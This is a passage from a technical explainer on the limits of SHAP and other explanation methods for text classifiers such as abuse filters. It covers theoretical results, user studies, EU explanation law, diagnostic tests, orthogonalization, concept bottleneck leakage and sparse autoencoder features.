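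Three invented classifiers show the difficulty. Their only input is the share of a message's letters that are capitals, and the message being explained has 50%. In the background sample, half of the messages have 10% capitals and half have 90%. The log-odds of abuse are:

| Share of capitals | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
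| Model C | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For a model with a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average output over the background sample. All three models predict 1 for this message and average −1 over the background, so the SHAP value is 2 for all three. But using slightly fewer capitals would lower the log-odds under model A, raise them under model B and leave them unchanged under model C, and a sender who knows only the SHAP value can't tell which model applies.

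### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the sender's problem as a statistical test. Suppose the two possibilities are that the output rises as the input increases near its present value, or that it falls. The sender may use any rule that turns the SHAP value into a verdict, including a rule that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises", taken for the rising model on which it does worst. Sensitivity is the same for "falls" and the falling models. The main theorem is

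specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

If a rule answers "rises" with probability q when the SHAP value is 2, it is right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always add up to 1. A coin toss that ignores the SHAP value also reaches 1, with 0.5 + 0.5, and so does always answering "falls", with 0 + 1. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the attribution can beat this total.

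The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the background sample lies outside the range of changes that interest the reader. Second, for any behaviour near the message, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption because training can shape their distant outputs more or less independently of the nearby ones. Linear models don't satisfy it, and a reader who knows that a model is linear can recover its slope by dividing the SHAP value by the input's distance from its average.

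In a text classifier, the age of an account, the numbers in an embedding and T all vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few values, which might include a word count. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the SHAP values of single words, because a word is either present or masked. Those values can still fail, as in the earlier example of "You are not a genius", where "genius" had a SHAP value of 0.5 but masking it lowered the log-odds by 3.

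The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, defined as working out whether increasing or decreasing an input gives the higher output on average. The other is finding spurious features, which means distinguishing a model that doesn't respond to small changes in an input from one whose output changes by at least a set amount. For very small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at the case being explained) gives the correct answer where SHAP may not.

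The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence from a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. They proved that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope for between 25% and 50% of the curves.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them text, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. On both tasks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing for almost every dataset. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

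The recourse experiment used a crude rule, which predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. This rule would be unreliable even for a linear model, where a better rule always works. For example, if f = 2x and x is below its average, the SHAP value is negative, although increasing x raises the output. So the experiment shows that a common way of reading SHAP values fails, but not that every other way would fail on trained networks. The results for spurious features are harder to dismiss, because that test used only the size of the attribution.

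As an alternative, they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most K per unit of input, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. Running the model on n random changes never raises a false alarm, and detects a real dependence with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Kδ))ⁿ

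With K = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features at the same settings. Querying a text-derived feature such as L directly means editing the message.

### Assuming that a missing attribute is unused

An auditor might wrongly conclude that a classifier treats all dialects alike because dialect doesn't appear in the explanation. A chart of E, L and T has no separate bar for dialect, so the bar for T includes any response to dialect. A surrogate tree that omits dialect doesn't show that the classifier ignores it either, since even a tree with perfect fidelity may leave out a feature the classifier uses. According to *How do I fool you?*, this can happen when the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the missing one, as a postcode may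 reveal a person's race.

Even an attribute with its own column can be missing from a global ranking, because averaging hides inputs that matter in only a few messages. If 2% of messages are in a dialect, a chart of the top ten features might well omit dialect even if it determined the classifier's output for many of them. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings makeshift, because they average scores designed to explain single predictions.

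Readers may also wrongly conclude from a SHAP value of zero that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. If the output of each of the three classifiers in the table were 2 higher at 10% and 90% capitals, the background average would be 1 and the SHAP value zero, but near 50%, models A and B would respond to capitals as strongly as before.

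*How do I fool you?* studied how readers react to a missing attribute by recruiting 47 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students first chose which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use. Race and gender topped the prohibited list, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the desirable one. Then 41 of the students saw either the paper's race-and-gender classifier, which used neither of these desirable facts, or one of three surrogates for it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

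| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The gap between these two figures and the 9.1% is too large to dismiss. Fidelity was high throughout, so it can't explain that gap. A warning that the explanations were only correlational didn't prevent the mistake.

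Explanations can also help. Students who saw the surrogate with race and gender distrusted the model almost exactly as often as those who saw the classifier itself. Six other students could explore several explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The group is very small, but this result suggests that auditors should ask for the attribute they care about instead of waiting for it to appear. A developer who wants to mislead auditors can also design a model or an explanation so that the result looks harmless.

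### Approving a model because its chart makes sense

Managers who approve a system rarely have time to test it, so they can easily accept a sensible-looking chart in place of a test. Even specialists do this. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists an income model built on 1994 US census records to which they had added errors. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, and this made the model's predictions spike at 38.

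Eleven people at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP to explain a tree-based model, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input and can be read directly from those curves. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong with age, and only one noticed that three job categories meant the same thing. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right," one SHAP user explained.

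Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, showing them either SHAP or GAM charts. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP charts. Few understood what either kind of chart measured. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on a chart of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a global chart. About half showed no understanding of the score.

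The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to whether they considered it ready for deployment. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness as low. One person saw a rearranged SHAP chart, whose ranking was plausible but wrong, and wrote that a college education, full-time private work, marriage and white race indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

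People with more machine learning experience, and people who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that charts reassure people most when they don't quite understand them. The study used tabular census data, so its results may not carry over to text. Shaded words are easier to read than a plot of numbers, but that probably also makes it easier to invent an explanation for them.

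### Preferring an explanation and understanding it

Surveys often ask people which explanation they like, but liking an explanation doesn't show that they understand the model. In *CHiRPE*, 28 clinical experts rated seven ways of presenting SHAP values for a BERT classifier of psychosis risk, scoring each from 1 to 5 for interpretability. Bar charts of single words scored 2.18, shaded text 2.50, and bar charts of symptoms 3.71. A symptom chart combined with a written summary scored highest, at 4.32.

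Clinicians understandably prefer the written summaries, because they think in terms of symptoms and a list of words lacks context. But the written summaries contain more than SHAP values, since a language model composed them from an influential sentence, the sentences around it and a quotation from the interview. Clinicians might rate a fluent clinical note highly even if it had little to do with how BERT reached its prediction. The classifier's input was also summarized by another language model, so the explanation starts from a summary of what the patient said rather than the patient's own words.

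The ten-minute questionnaire collected ratings and comments, which don't measure understanding. For that, the researchers would have needed to give the clinicians a task, such as predicting BERT's output for a new interview or identifying its errors. The clinicians also rated how well each format matched their clinical reasoning, and the new formats again got higher ratings. But a format that matches a clinician's reasoning may be the most convincing one even when the classifier used something else entirely. The earlier survey that compared TransSHAP charts with LIME charts has the same limitation.

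In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who said they were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (the correlation was 0.49). Some participants also used the charts as their designers intended. One asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?", and another, with two months' experience, worried about the same spike. However, no group worked without charts, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have found the faults just by looking at the data.

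There is even less evidence about moderators. Dhara and Sheth suggest that explanations could help people review a classifier's decisions, but no moderators took part in their study. A fairly easy way to test this would be to give two groups of moderators the same flagged messages, show explanations to only one group, and compare how many errors each group corrects.

### What EU law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An Austrian court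 asked the EU's Court of Justice what a company has to provide, and the Court ruled on 27 February 2025.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

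Suppose a marketplace automatically closes a seller's account for abusive messages and, when asked why, provides a chart of insults and exclamation marks. If the classifier also relies on something the chart omits, the explanation would probably be inadequate. The seller would not learn from the chart that a language model had scored the full text, or which changes would have led to a different result. A surrogate tree has the further problem that its rules only approximate the procedure the company applied.

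Adding T would make the chart less misleading, but the seller would still learn only that the text got a high score. The company would give a better answer by stating that a language model scored the whole message and reporting what the classifier decided when run on altered versions. The Court's suggestion about different data is closer to the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend than to a list of SHAP values.

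Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Policy* that policymakers too often ignore the difference between a model that people can read directly and an explanation produced afterwards. They may have a commercial interest in this argument, since they run an AI business and the paper presents a new technique for explainable models. The difference still matters to the ruling, because the rules in a readable model are the ones the company actually applied.

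Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, where EU law doesn't already provide one. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, including ones used in employment, education and law enforcement. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary abuse filter on a discussion forum, but it could cover the same classifier if an employer used it to evaluate staff. It could also cover a model that marks school essays.

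On the most natural reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted amendments, known as the AI omnibus, that postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the omnibus doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

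The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until those rules apply. The omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, which lasts as long as their design doesn't change significantly. It is uncertain how useful Article 86 will be before December 2027.

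A feature-only chart would also be a weak answer under Article 86, because it would omit a main element of the decision whenever the text score was decisive. But the article is more about the decision than the model's inner workings. If a human moderator reviewed a flagged message and removed it for calling a colleague an idiot, a short statement saying so and explaining what the classifier contributed might be enough, without any SHAP values.

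## Tests and model designs that expose or shrink the unexplained part

A moderation team can measure how much of its classifier's behaviour the hand-crafted features miss by running the classifier on suitable messages and counting the changes in its output, without examining the transformer's internals. The team can also build a different model in which named features account for more of each prediction, but this often lowers accuracy or moves the use of context somewhere harder to see.

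### Leaving the transformer out

The easiest test is to train a second classifier on exclamation marks (E) and listed insults (L) alone, then compare it with the full classifier on new messages. If the two are equally accurate, the transformer adds little and the team could drop it. If the full classifier is clearly better, the text contains useful information that E and L miss.

That information may have little to do with context. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, trained classifiers to tell human stories from AI-written ones, with an average length of about 5,000 words. One classifier used 257 features of the narrative, such as how often the story jumps in time:

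| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Narrative features | 93.2 |
| Narrative and style features | 96.0 |
| 5,000 weighted word counts | 99.7 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 99.9 |

A model based on word counts closes almost the whole gap between the feature-based models and ModernBERT, so most of ModernBERT's lead can be achieved without reading words in context. A team that runs this test should therefore include a word-count model as an intermediate step. It should also count the messages on which the classifiers disagree, because two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

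### Shuffling the transformer score

In a stacked model, the team can keep the classifier fixed and shuffle the transformer score T among the messages, as Skurla and colleagues did with their class probabilities. Shuffling across all messages removes everything T contributes, including the information it shares with the features, since messages with a listed insult tend to have high scores. To isolate what the features miss, the team can shuffle T only among messages with the same E and L. Each message then gets a score that is typical for its E and L but comes from another message.

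If few decisions change, E and L already contained most of what the classifier needed from T. Many changes mean that the classifier was distinguishing between texts with identical features.

Suppose that, in the invented sample of 1,000 messages used earlier, E and L record only whether a message contains an exclamation mark or a listed insult. The classifier flags 45 of the 50 messages with both, so after shuffling, each of those 45 has a 90% chance of staying flagged. It flags 15 of the 750 with neither, and each of those 15 has a 2% chance. Across all four profiles, about 45 of the 80 flagged messages would stay flagged.

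This kind of shuffling also suits fusion models, where the team would swap whole embeddings between messages with the same feature values. The insult count always matches the text behind the new embedding, so the classifier never receives an impossible combination. With dozens of features, however, few messages have identical values. The team would have to group messages with similar values, and the result would include some effects of the features.

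### Matched pairs and edited messages

Shuffling produces a number but doesn't show the reasons behind it. To find them, the team can look for pairs of messages with equal features but different predictions. The invented sample contains 294,500 pairs with equal E and L, and in 12,500 of them the classifier gives the two messages different predictions. That is too many to read, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that share the most words.

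Some pairs will differ only because the list is missing an insult. Others will differ because one message makes an insult that the other denies or quotes. Pairs with exactly the same words, like the idiot and genius messages, are the clearest evidence that context matters, but they are rare in real data, so the team will probably have to write them.

The team can edit a message to test one feature at a time. For example, they could replace "idiot" with "halfwit", if "halfwit" isn't on the list. This changes L from 1 to 0 and keeps the meaning about the same. If the classifier no longer flags the message, it has changed its decision for a bad reason, whatever the SHAP chart shows.

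With a stacked model, the team can also test whether the change in prediction came through L or T by running the final classifier with the new L and the old T. If the prediction falls, the final classifier depended on the list. If it falls only when the new T is also used, the transformer's output changed in response to the new word. Because "halfwit" might be slightly milder or less common in the transformer's training data, the team should try several replacements and ask people whether each one keeps the original meaning.

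The opposite edit changes the meaning but not the features. "You are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" have the same E and L, so any difference between their predictions must come from the transformer. Russell and colleagues applied a similar idea to their narrative features. After they edited stories for style, their classifier still reached a macro F1 of 93.9, which suggests that it had not been using those features as proxies for style.

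Finally, the team should retrain the transformer with several random seeds and repeat the tests. Bogaert and colleagues found that word scores can vary a lot between equally accurate models. If the test results also vary, a result from one training run is weak evidence about the method in general.

### A short report for the message classifier

A report on these tests could fit in one table. The numbers here are invented. The last column gives the range over five retrained versions, and the two simpler models have no range because they contain no transformer.

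| Test | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the full classifier | 0.80 | 0.79–0.81 |
| F1 score of a model using word counts | 0.67 | – |
| F1 score of a model using only E and L | 0.55 | – |
| Flags that survive shuffling T among all messages | 25% | 20–31% |
| Flags that survive shuffling T among messages with equal E and L | 57% | 54–60% |
| Pairs with a listed insult and equal E and L that get different decisions | 31% | 27–35% |
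| Flags that survive replacing a listed insult with an unlisted one | 90% | 84–93% |
| Flags that survive removing exclamation marks | 90% | 82–94% |
| Flags that survive adding "not" so that the message denies the insult | 23% | 12–41% |

The team could report in words that insults and exclamation marks predict fairly well which messages the classifier flags, but that the classifier seldom needs either. Word counts also provide about half of the accuracy that the transformer adds to E and L. The classifier usually detects negated insults, but how reliably it does so depends on the training run. A manager would learn more from this than from a bar for T, and a developer would learn that negation needs work.

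These figures measure what the classifier did, or what a simpler model could do, under stated conditions. They do not divide a prediction into shares, so it does not matter to them that credit can be split between the features and the text in more than one way.

### Orthogonalization

If the team does want a coefficient for the insult count, it can settle the division of credit by rule. Orthogonalization gives the features everything they can express and leaves the rest to the network. Rügamer and colleagues developed it for semi-structured networks, which add an ordinary regression to a neural network:

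η = Xβ + Uγ

For a message classifier, η would be the log-odds. X is the table of features with one row per message, and β holds their coefficients. U is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and γ holds the weights that turn it into a contribution to the log-odds. The method replaces U with (I − P)U, where I is the identity matrix and

P = X (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ

Multiplying a column of U by P gives the best linear prediction of that column from the features, so multiplying it by I − P leaves only what the features can't predict linearly.

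The three messages used earlier to show that the division isn't unique had log-odds of 3 (the idiot message), −2 (the genius message) and −4 ("Congratulations!!!"). The insult count had a coefficient of 2 in one version of the model and 0.5 in the other. If X includes a column of ones as well as the insult count, the projection gives the count a coefficient of 4.5 in both versions. This is the difference between 0.5, the average log-odds of the two messages with one insult each, and −4, the log-odds of the message with none. The network's remaining contribution is +2.5 for the idiot message and −2.5 for the genius message.

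Because the two parts no longer overlap, the variance of the log-odds also splits exactly between them. Here the features account for 52% and the network for 48%.

The coefficient of 4.5 is unique because of a convention that attributes to the insult count the effect of everything that accompanies insults in this sample. If people who use insults also tend to write "you", the coefficient includes the effect of "you" as well. Messages from another forum would give a different coefficient for the same model. Removing the column of ones would also change the coefficient, to 0.5.

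What remains in the network can include interactions between features as well as context, because, as *deepregression* explains, the projection doesn't stop the network from learning them. For example, a joint effect of insults and exclamation marks would stay in the network unless the team added a column for the product of the two.

### What the projection costs

Applying the projection during training has side effects, which Rügamer analysed in 2023. Networks usually train on small batches. If a batch has fewer cases than there are features, the features can reproduce any set of numbers for those cases, so the projection removes the network's contribution entirely. With the 61 essay features of Hemenway and Wolfe and batches of 32 essays, the network would contribute nothing. Training also takes longer, and each prediction depends on the other cases in its batch.

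Rügamer's remedy is to train the network without any constraint and apply the projection once at the end:

β_new = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ Uγ

This moves the linear effects from the network to the features, and the two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same. On a standard dataset of aircraft wing noise, projecting after training instead of during it reduced the mean squared error from 113 to 14. A model with no network had an error of 119, so the network contributed little when the projection was applied during training. The difference was small on some of the other five datasets.

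Fitting a linear regression to the finished model's log-odds would give exactly β_new. Orthogonalization after training is therefore a linear surrogate, and the features' 52% in the example is its R². Its advantage over an ordinary surrogate is that it keeps the leftover part as a separate term in the model. A team with an existing classifier could do the same calculation without building a semi-structured network.

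When one of the inputs is text, the team has to make sure the projection happens at all. Rügamer and colleagues applied their framework to the prices of Airbnb apartments in Munich, using the number of beds, other listed features, photographs and the written description. Their framework applies the projection to a network only if the network's inputs also appear among the features. The description is a separate input, so its network would skip the projection, even though the text may well mention the number of beds. The listed features drove most of the predictions, and the text and images added little. With a stronger text model, some of the effect of beds could be attributed to the text.

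### Features that a language model extracts

Another design removes the contextual part from the final decision. The model first turns each text into named features, then classifies it from those alone. Word counts are poor features for many tasks, so researchers have started using large language models to fill in the feature values.

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, tried this on five datasets. In the automatic version, GPT-4o read 40 example rows and proposed features, and a smaller model assigned their values to every text. Conventional classifiers made of many trees then predicted the labels:

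| Task | Most common class or random guess | Word counts | Extracted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate of coronavirus papers | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Expert grade of Czech research papers | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Purpose of a bank customer's question | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Type of food hazard | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

These figures are accuracies, which make the hate speech result look worse than it is. The classifier using extracted features found 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for the one using word counts, but it also raised many more false alarms. On the two sets of research papers, Balek and colleagues also had Llama 2 fill in values for features the researchers had chosen. Accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on one set and 5 on the other than with a model using embeddings from SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific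 text.

The final classifier is much easier to discuss than an embedding, because its inputs have names such as "rigor" and "novelty". But the transformer now produces the feature values, and nobody can see how. On the food hazard task, where the extracted features did best, the top feature in the SHAP chart was the language model's prediction of the hazard type. For that feature, the chart is no more informative than a single bar for T.

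A feature's name can also be a poor description of what its values measure, as with some of Hemenway and Wolfe's essay features. The language model's "grammar" feature correlated at 0.14 with the results of an ordinary grammar checker. Yet it correlated at 0.22 with the experts' grades, while the grammar checker's results had practically no correlation with them. The language model had evidently picked up something relevant to quality, but it is doubtful that "grammar" is the right word for it. Balek and colleagues also asked 41 people to rate the relevance of the proposed features. Most features did well, but these ratings test only the names, not the values.

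The gap matters when people act on the features. One rule learned from the Czech papers associates raising "rigor" from medium to high with a better grade, and the researchers suggest using such rules to improve articles. But the values come from abstracts, so an author could raise the score by rewriting the abstract without changing the research.

Russell and colleagues checked their extracted values more directly. A language model assigned the narrative features five times, and the runs agreed at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 240 items, the model's agreement with human readers was 0.84. Figures like these give reason to believe that a feature measures what its name says, and a team that uses extracted features should ask for them.

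### Seventeen features for textual entailment

The extraction step can be fairly traceable. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) use a logistic regression to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its inputs are 17 features computed from word embeddings, a grammatical analysis and ConceptNet, a public database of relations between everyday concepts. One feature is the share of words in the first sentence that match words in the second.

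The model was right on 83% of test pairs from SICK, a standard dataset. With the "neither" pairs removed, it reached 96%, compared with 98% for RoBERTa. That is a small gap for a model with 17 inputs, but the sentences in SICK are short and simple by design, and always answering "follows" would score 66% on the reduced set.

Torres-Moreno and colleagues also combined their model with BERT, and accuracy on the full set rose by only half a percentage point. They take this as a sign that the features capture the essentials. But BERT could add little in this setup, because the system used it only when the feature model had predicted "neither".

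In one case, the model was 99.5% sure, wrongly, that a sentence about a woman "putting away an instrument" implies one in which she is "playing an instrument". ConceptNet links instruments with playing, but no feature represents the fact that nobody plays an instrument while putting it away. BERT would never have received this pair, because the model's answer wasn't "neither".

The design let the researchers trace the mistake to a link in ConceptNet. Someone can then correct that link or add a feature that outweighs it. If RoBERTa had made a similar mistake, the researchers would have had to guess the cause.

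### Forcing BERT through human concepts

A concept bottleneck model keeps the transformer but makes it score a list of named concepts, and the final decision uses only those scores. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built one for insurance claims. It classifies the insured driver as liable, partly liable or not liable based on a description of a car accident.

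People first read 2,000 statements and marked passages that expressed one of eight concepts, such as the other driver taking no defensive action. For each concept, the model averages BERT's vectors for the marked sentences into a prototype. Given a new statement, it finds the sentence closest to each prototype and uses the similarity as the concept's score. An expert decided in advance whether each concept counts for or against each outcome, so training could change the size of a concept's weight but not its sign.

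Kenny and Shah ran the same experiment on beer reviews, with concepts such as a good aroma. "Concept accuracy" is how often the correct concept scored highest for a labelled sentence:

| Model | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: concept accuracy | Beer: accuracy | Beer: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Concepts, each sentence read separately | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
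| Concepts, sentences read in context | 66.3% | 19.8% | 85.1% | 20.4% |

The last row shows the most accurate of three ways to summarize a sentence in context. Processing each sentence separately lowered accuracy by 7.34 percentage points on average. Processing sentences in context recovered most or all of that loss but made the concepts much less reliable, probably because each sentence's vector then contained information from the rest of the text. Neither method gave both accurate decisions and recognisable concepts in these experiments.

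Even the recognisable concepts are limited as explanations, because Kenny and Shah chose broad ones that would apply to many accidents, including "insured driver liable". Saying that the driver is liable because a sentence resembles others marked "liable" nearly repeats the answer. A narrower concept, such as running a red light, would explain more but need far more labelled examples.

Kenny and Shah then tested the model with eight professional claims adjusters. Each adjuster judged four statements without help and four with the model's prediction and the most important sentence shown. With help, they took 110 seconds per statement on average, compared with 123 without, and rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 6.4. Because the adjusters were nearly always right, Kenny and Shah call the extra confidence appropriate.

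With only eight participants, these gains are too small to build on. The reported significant result (p < 0.02) compares the five adjusters who became faster with the three who became slower, and groups formed this way will almost always differ. The only wrong answer came from an adjuster who had the model's help. No group saw predictions from the original BERT, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped or whether any prediction would have worked as well.

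### Information that leaks through concepts

A bottleneck can also let context through unnoticed. Suppose a moderation model has to decide from one concept, "contains an insult", which it scores between 0 and 1. Both the idiot and the genius message contain one, but the model might learn during training to score the abusive message 0.99 and the compliment 0.80. Both scores are correct about the concept, and a final rule that flags everything above 0.9 gets both decisions right. The difference between the scores encodes information about the whole sentence, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model flags messages just because they contain insults.

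Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) demonstrates it with an artificial task in which the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. The scores for a concept showed structure beyond its presence or absence. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes this extra structure, but it would also make the idiot and genius messages in the example identical again.

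High concept accuracy doesn't rule leakage out, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It proposes training two simple classifiers, one on the model's concept scores and one on the true concept labels. If the model's scores predict the final answer better than the truth does, they must contain something extra. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a related measure:

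leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

The best accuracy that any rule based on the true concepts could reach is calculated in the same way as the limit on a surrogate tree's fidelity, but with the true labels in place of the classifier's predictions. If that maximum is 96% and the model reaches 98%, at least 2 percentage points of its accuracy come from leakage.

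Leakage also undermines a main attraction of these models, that people can correct a concept and see the decision change. If a moderator corrected the compliment's score from 0.80 to 1, because the message does contain an insult, the model would flag it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that such corrections can lower accuracy because they overwrite the hidden information.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four model designs for images by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.002. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts didn't explain the decision even though they leaked little.

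### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

All these designs start with concepts that people chose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features first, and people then examine each one and try to name it. It is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal vector as a combination of a few features drawn from the thousands it has learned. These features could in principle describe the contextual part using what the transformer itself represents.

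Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect a model's output. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive film reviews using 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, and computed SHAP values for both. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

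| Classifier that SHAP explained | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The correlations with the size of the measured effects are modest but statistically significant, while those with their direction are not significant. SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

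The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. With a linear classifier, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights avoid this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP values for single sentences also did better than the averages, but among active features their correlation with direction was only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

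The mismatch could also come from a difference between the classifiers and GPT-2. SHAP explained the two classifiers, while the interventions changed the underlying language model. A feature can help a classifier recognise praise even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to predict the next word.

Another test used edited sentences, so the cause of the change was known. When the researchers added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52%, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, each by too little to detect. All of these results come from one layer of one small, old model, so they may not carry over to a fine-tuned BERT.
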